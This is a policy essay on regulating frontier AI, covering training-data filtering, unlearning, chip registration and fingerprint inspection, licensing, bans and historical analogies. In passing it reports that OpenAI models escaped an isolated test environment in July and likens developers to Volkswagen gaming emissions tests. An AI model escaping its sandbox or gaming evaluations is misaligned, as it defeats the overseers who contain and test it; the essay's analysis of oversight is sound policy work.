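Filtering training data has worked fairly well for facts about biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small language models on text after removing material relevant to biological weapons. The models knew much less about this subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but performed about as well on unrelated tests. They did not readily regain the knowledge even when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats.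 But the models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool might regain some of the ability.

Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods for making models forget facts. When they retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A ban on a capability would therefore have to specify how hard testers should try to restore it.

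Hacking depends more on general skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The filter therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement:

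(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors in it and plan a series of steps can use the same skills to attack a program or repair it. Under the British draft, Moonshot's filter might count as one of the required precautions, yet the new model would still be far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot could perhaps have reduced the score further by removing more programming material, but that would have made the model less useful to programmers.

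The problem is worse for AI research, which draws on programming, statistics and experimental design, skills that biologists and engineers also need. A model must also understand false beliefs to write a detective story or warn someone about fraud, so it would be very hard to remove the ability to deceive without removing much else.

Supporters of a ban can reply that some abilities are dangerous enough to give up despite their benefits. This argument is most convincing for detailed help with biological weapons, because few people need it and filtering it out seems to remove little else of value. For AI research, a government could instead leave the ability in place and forbid companies to let models run the research without close human supervision. Under this use prohibition, a hospital could keep a model that its developer could not use freely to build the next one. But the forbidden work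 would happen on the developer's own computers, where outsiders would struggle to see it.

### Checking compliance through chips

Regulators could look for the computing power used to train a forbidden model more easily than for the model itself. Frontier developers train with thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could register chips as they leave the factory and track them to data centres, much as they monitor ozone-depleting chemicals at a few plants.

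Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what registered chips are doing in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data and earlier versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
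4. They repeat small parts of the declared runs to check that these produce the recorded weights.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a share *f* of all chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a country has a million chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. A sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one used in the secret run. The fingerprint would then not match any declared run.

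This works only if the register is complete and nobody can tamper with the fingerprints. Smugglers already evade American controls on chip exports. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. If enough chips were smuggled, even perfect inspection of the registered ones would be useless. China can also make its own chips, so it would have to allow checks at its factories.

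The size of the run also matters. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run at the American bill's threshold would therefore need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 290,000 days on one chip, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A patient developer could use 1,000 chips for 290 days. These chips would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, so they could fit in an ordinary industrial building, and newer chips would do the same work with less equipment. A run a hundred times larger would be much harder to hide. Regulators could therefore enforce a ban on the largest runs more reliably than a pause on everything above 10²⁵ operations.

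Inspectors would also have to examine the models that companies declare. The British draft would let them enter a company's premises, copy records and test its AI systems. They could forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so the company would find it harder to train its next model to pass them. If they found a serious danger, the government could order the company to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order.

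Companies would worry about inspectors learning their secrets, as drug companies did during the failed negotiations over inspections for biological weapons. Fingerprints would help because inspectors could use them to check that a training run matches its record without seeing the weights, but an inspector who repeats part of a run still needs the data and code. Rival governments would probably want secure equipment that both sides trusted. A recent RAND strategy recommends that the United States build technology to verify possible agreements and learn more about computing power at home and abroad, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473*. These tools do not yet exist in a form that could support a treaty.

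### Other countries, better algorithms and published weights

Critics object that a national ban would let countries without one take the lead. Some people in the technology industry told Casar that they opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The British draft illustrates the critics' concern, because it covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom. A London team that designed a model for training in an American data centre would probably break the law, but the company could move the team to California.

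Supporters answer that one country has to act first and that both bills would make their governments seek a worldwide ban. The British draft also calls for a treaty with measures to induce other countries to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits did. Countries would have more reason to stay out of an AI treaty, because the American government expects AI to decide a struggle between great powers, and nobody expected that of cheap refrigerants. The United States would probably have to make China a credible offer before starting a long pause at home.

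Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate it falls tenfold in a little over two years:

8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴, and its developer could train it below the computing threshold. This could happen sooner if AI speeds up research. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more universities and ordinary companies and makes prohibited training runs easier to hide. Supporters of a ban on automated AI research can reply that it would also slow the improvement of algorithms, so limits on computing power would stay useful for longer.

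Published weights are harder to control because nobody can recall every copy. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after releasing the model. Running or modifying a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspections of large data centres would not find most copies. The American bill forbids possession of any system that can get around restrictions to hack into computers, so it could criminalise people who legally downloaded such a model before the law existed. A ban could still stop American companies from publishing the weights of more capable models and limit large training runs that build on copies already in circulation.

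## The argument over which form fits frontier AI

People who agree that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about whether to start with principles, licences or bans. They differ mainly over how much regulators know, how far companies will cooperate and how bad the worst outcome could be. Schuett and colleagues make the most detailed case for starting with principles, in a 2024 proposal that they revised in August 2025.

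### Principles first, rules later

Under their proposal, the law would at first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how they do this, and some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. Meanwhile, governments would hire enough specialists to judge the companies' work themselves. As good practices emerged, specific rules would replace many of the principles.

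Some requirements can be specific from the start, so the proposal involves two decisions about each one. The first is how specific it should be at most. That depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how far the firms' interests match the public's. The second is whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details. It should be whichever has the knowledge, can update the requirement quickly and has interests close to the public's.

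Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023, one of which is having a safety framework. Experts disagreed about which safeguards each dangerous ability requires, and nobody had established good methods for testing, so any detailed rule would have been partly guesswork. On the second question, the companies held most of the relevant knowledge. Schuett and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require a framework and describe its main parts, while regulators review what each company writes.

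The answers are nearly the opposite for a second practice, reporting information about models. Governments already know roughly what to ask for, and companies have a reason to withhold it, to protect trade secrets. Regulators also have long experience of collecting information from firms, so they could write a precise list of what companies must report now. California's law follows a similar division. It lets developers choose their own risk thresholds but sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

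American nuclear regulation moved in the other direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference: the first regulators knew more about nuclear technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it.

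### The seven assumptions in 2026

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their proposal. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is contested, and the evidence has changed since they wrote.

| Assumption | Evidence by December 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in July; but direct tests now show what models can do in hacking | Mostly |
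| Many safety practices are immature | OpenAI still calls full safety cases an aspiration, but its rules on isolation and shutdown are specific | Partly |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | OpenAI rebuilt its research safeguards within months; outsiders have also contributed, for example on filtering training data | Mostly |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened promises because of competition | Yes |
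| Regulators lack expertise and information | The EU learned of the July break-in from a blog post; but Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself | Less than in 2024 |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August | Unknown |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | The leading companies kept releasing models while the rules were unsettled; smaller developers have less money for lawyers | For the largest |

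The second assumption has weakened most. After the break-ins of 2026, a regulator could reasonably require every frontier developer to keep training runs off the live internet and to stop a run within a fixed time. There is much less agreement about when to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a developer can release a model gradually, limit who may use it or keep it on its own servers, and that different levels of risk may call for different choices. A broad principle still suits that decision better than a single rule.

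The sixth assumption matters most, because the proposal depends on regulators recognising a bad safety plan. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. That is often true, but New Zealand's building inspectors had to judge unfamiliar walls against a broad goal and approved thousands that later leaked. If AI regulators do no better, developers will be almost as free under a principle as under no law.

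The fourth assumption supports both sides. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to prevent both. California adopted flexible duties without requiring outside audits, so it will not be a fair test of their proposal.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

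A law must also specify whom it covers. Most AI laws identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes covering large developers, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI.

Critics of training thresholds argue that the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it had learned to reason before answering. Such models do better when they get more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training power is also hard to measure. Legislators would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the power that another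 model used to write the training data. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a more efficient model that falls below the threshold but was designed by a model above it.

If a law's threshold were based directly on dangerous abilities, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

Some dangers also come from the company as a whole. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. A company might also have a highly skilled agent that knows little about dangerous biology and a weaker model that has the biological data, and someone using both could do more harm than with either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank as an institution.

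The July break-in strengthens their case, because requiring the company to control everything it trains would have prevented the dispute over whether EU law covers research models.

A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They have no good answer to another objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Governments might then want to restrict who can possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

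The second objection has become more serious because anyone can now download a model as good at hacking as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American spending threshold does not affect downloaded copies.

This approach is compatible with starting from principles, because Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what covered companies should have to do. The requirements could range from publishing information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. The FRONTIER Act already combines thresholds for models with thresholds for companies.

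### Permission before release

Approval regulation goes further than either proposal by making a developer wait for the government's consent. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan find that regulators of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation commonly set the acceptable level of risk and require makers to show they meet it. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year. British operators must show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it is worth. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits.

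*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points at which the government could require approval: training, the release of weights, and access through the developer's own servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in approval for training. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually might have to wait for permission, as they would for a rocket launch.

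Approval is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a mistaken approval is much harder to correct once the weights are public than when users access the model through the developer's servers. Approval before training could prevent accidents like the July break-in, but there is no finished model to test at that stage.

Licensing has recently gained support in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. They say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. A draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the Senate draft that Stan described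 in September.

Even the bill to ban superintelligence relies partly on licences, and a strict enough licence is hard to distinguish from a ban. The head of the new AI department could redefine which "advanced" AI needs a licence as the technology progresses (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

Requiring approval makes whoever has the most evidence produce it, and it lets the government act before anyone gets hurt. But regulators may become too cautious. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that regulators get the blame when they approve something harmful but little credit when they approve something useful. It says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. It also estimates that deliberately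 infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved thousands of lives.

An AI approval scheme could be as slow as earlier ones, although *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* states that it would necessarily be more agile. The EU left Pioneer's application to sell its modified maize undecided for more than a decade. A frontier AI model can be obsolete within a year, well before a process that slow would reach a decision.

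### When a ban would be worth its cost

A simple calculation can compare a ban with a performance standard. Let *D* be the expected loss from AI catastrophes in a year with no rule, in billions of dollars. A rule removes a share *s* of that loss and costs *c* a year, including the benefits that people give up. The total loss under the rule is

(1 − *s*)*D* + *c*

Suppose a standard removes 60% of the loss and costs 2, while a ban removes 80% and costs 50. The ban is better if

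0.2*D* + 50 < 0.4*D* + 2

which means that *D* must exceed 240. The ban might also drive some developers to places where nobody monitors them. If its *s* falls to 0.5 as a result, the ban removes less of the loss than the standard and costs more, so it never wins. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice changes with *D*:

| Expected loss with no rule | With the standard | With the effective ban | With the leaky ban |
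|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 50.4 | 51 |
| 100 | 42 | 70 | 100 |
| 240 | 98 | 98 | 170 |
| 500 | 202 | 150 | 300 |

For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, *D* reaches $240 billion when the yearly chance is 0.24%. Nobody can measure such a chance, and an expert who puts it at 0.1% would choose a different rule from one who puts it at 1%, even if they agreed about everything else. The choice also depends heavily on how much more effective the ban is. If the ban removed 65% of the loss instead of 80%, *D* would have to exceed $960 billion.

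The calculation leaves out irreversibility. A government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. Some supporters of a ban would add that such a loss can't be measured in money. As *D* grows without limit, the cost of the rule becomes negligible and the choice depends only on *s*. This favours the effective ban but would not justify the leaky one, even if the loss were infinite.

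It also leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 300, and otherwise brings benefits of 60. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 300 = 24

so release is better than a permanent ban, which is worth nothing. But suppose a delay would reduce the benefits by 20 and reveal for certain whether the model is safe. The developer would then release it only if it was safe, and waiting would be worth

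0.9 × (60 − 20) = 36

If the delay taught nobody anything and the developer then released the model anyway, the value would fall to 36 − 30 = 6, and releasing at once would have been better. A temporary ban is therefore most useful if researchers can study the danger during the ban. According to AI Impacts, opponents of cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but they have also blocked small experiments that could provide the evidence.

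The best argument for prohibition is that advanced AI could cause harm that is large, irreversible and hard to predict, as Behrens and Özcan describe it. Developers and regulators usually learn from accidents, but they might not survive the first one. If nobody can estimate the danger, supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that the developer should bear the burden of delay.

Waiting also has dangers. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that safe advanced AI could help people prevent other catastrophes, and that a permanent ban would make preventing them harder. He accepts that giving up some forms of AI permanently could still be right if the chance of making them safe were extremely small. People disagree widely about that chance, so the case for a pause with research is stronger than the case for a permanent ban.

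The calculation also treats the two rules as alternatives, but a government could ban a few abilities, set standards for others and apply a general duty of care to the rest.

### What other technologies can suggest

Both sides also appeal to history. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that each suits a different kind of AI:

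- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, they could borrow from nuclear controls.
- If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to industry, as the US government did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer advises against strict controls like those on encryption and suggests shared professional norms, as in genetic engineering.

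Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Vermeer stresses that inspectors could track physical things, such as uranium and weapons tests, more easily than knowledge.

The US attempt to restrict encryption is a warning about bans. In the 1970s academics invented a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages, and American intelligence officials feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users still obtained it, and American software companies lost sales. Weakened versions made for export also left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Free-speech lawsuits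 helped end the controls, and a ban on publishing model weights might face similar challenges.

As of 2026, frontier AI fits two of Vermeer's categories, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that governments could track, but running a published model does not.

Vermeer also predicted that a moratorium on AI would probably fail unless people agreed about the risks, though a serious incident might change this. The prediction has been correct so far. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its own work, but governments and rival companies did not agree to stop.

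Maas is more hopeful about restraint. Governments gave up radiological weapons, weather warfare and nuclear-powered aircraft, and never built a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They also abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. AI Impacts adds that people resisted nuclear power, reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, and deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials, despite the benefits of all three.

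### Why the historical record is hard to use

We cannot use these lists to estimate how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for technologies that somebody gave up because of harm to others, so even a hundred examples would not show whether people resist half of all tempting technologies or one in a thousand. Vermeer chose four cases mainly because influential people were already comparing them with AI. That is a good reason to examine them, but they may not be typical.

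Maas identifies a bias in the other direction. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, and people tend to assume in hindsight that they would never have worked, so the true number of cases could be much higher than the lists suggest. Nuclear weapons are unusual because historians can count both the programmes that succeeded and those that did not. If ten of the 31 to 38 countries with programmes built a bomb, about 70% did not. But that figure comes from a single technology that needs rare materials, so it is a poor guide to the chance of stopping AI.

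The answer also depends on how we define the technologies we compare. Vermeer says that genetic engineering, unlike AI, does not have both civilian and military uses. This is true only because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate technology. If we count them as part of genetic engineering, the analogy with AI becomes much less reassuring.

Even where people did show restraint, the reason is often unclear. In one of Maas's examples, English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Other projects ended because of cost, political infighting or a change of government. AI Impacts has a related doubt about its own cases. Reflecting sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but no company could easily charge people for the cooling. AI companies have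 more to lose by stopping because they can charge their customers. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI developers can sell each new model.

History is a better guide to how rules fail than to how often they succeed. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests because it could recognise the test and gained from passing it. An AI developer could have the same ability and incentive, even though AI differs from cars in other ways.

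Several differences between AI and earlier technologies still limit what regulators can borrow. One is that AI changes much faster than most technologies they have dealt with. At the pace METR recently measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 300-fold in two and a half years, the time NIH took to revise its first rules on genetic engineering.

AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium, but anyone with a model's weights can duplicate them almost for free. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. If so, the level of compliance that has kept nuclear power fairly safe would not be enough, because one violation could cause a global catastrophe.

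AI is also far more general than CFC-113. Electronics firms could give up that solvent once they had another way to clean circuit boards, and few other people noticed. A ban on models that can find flaws in software would affect every company that writes or uses software.
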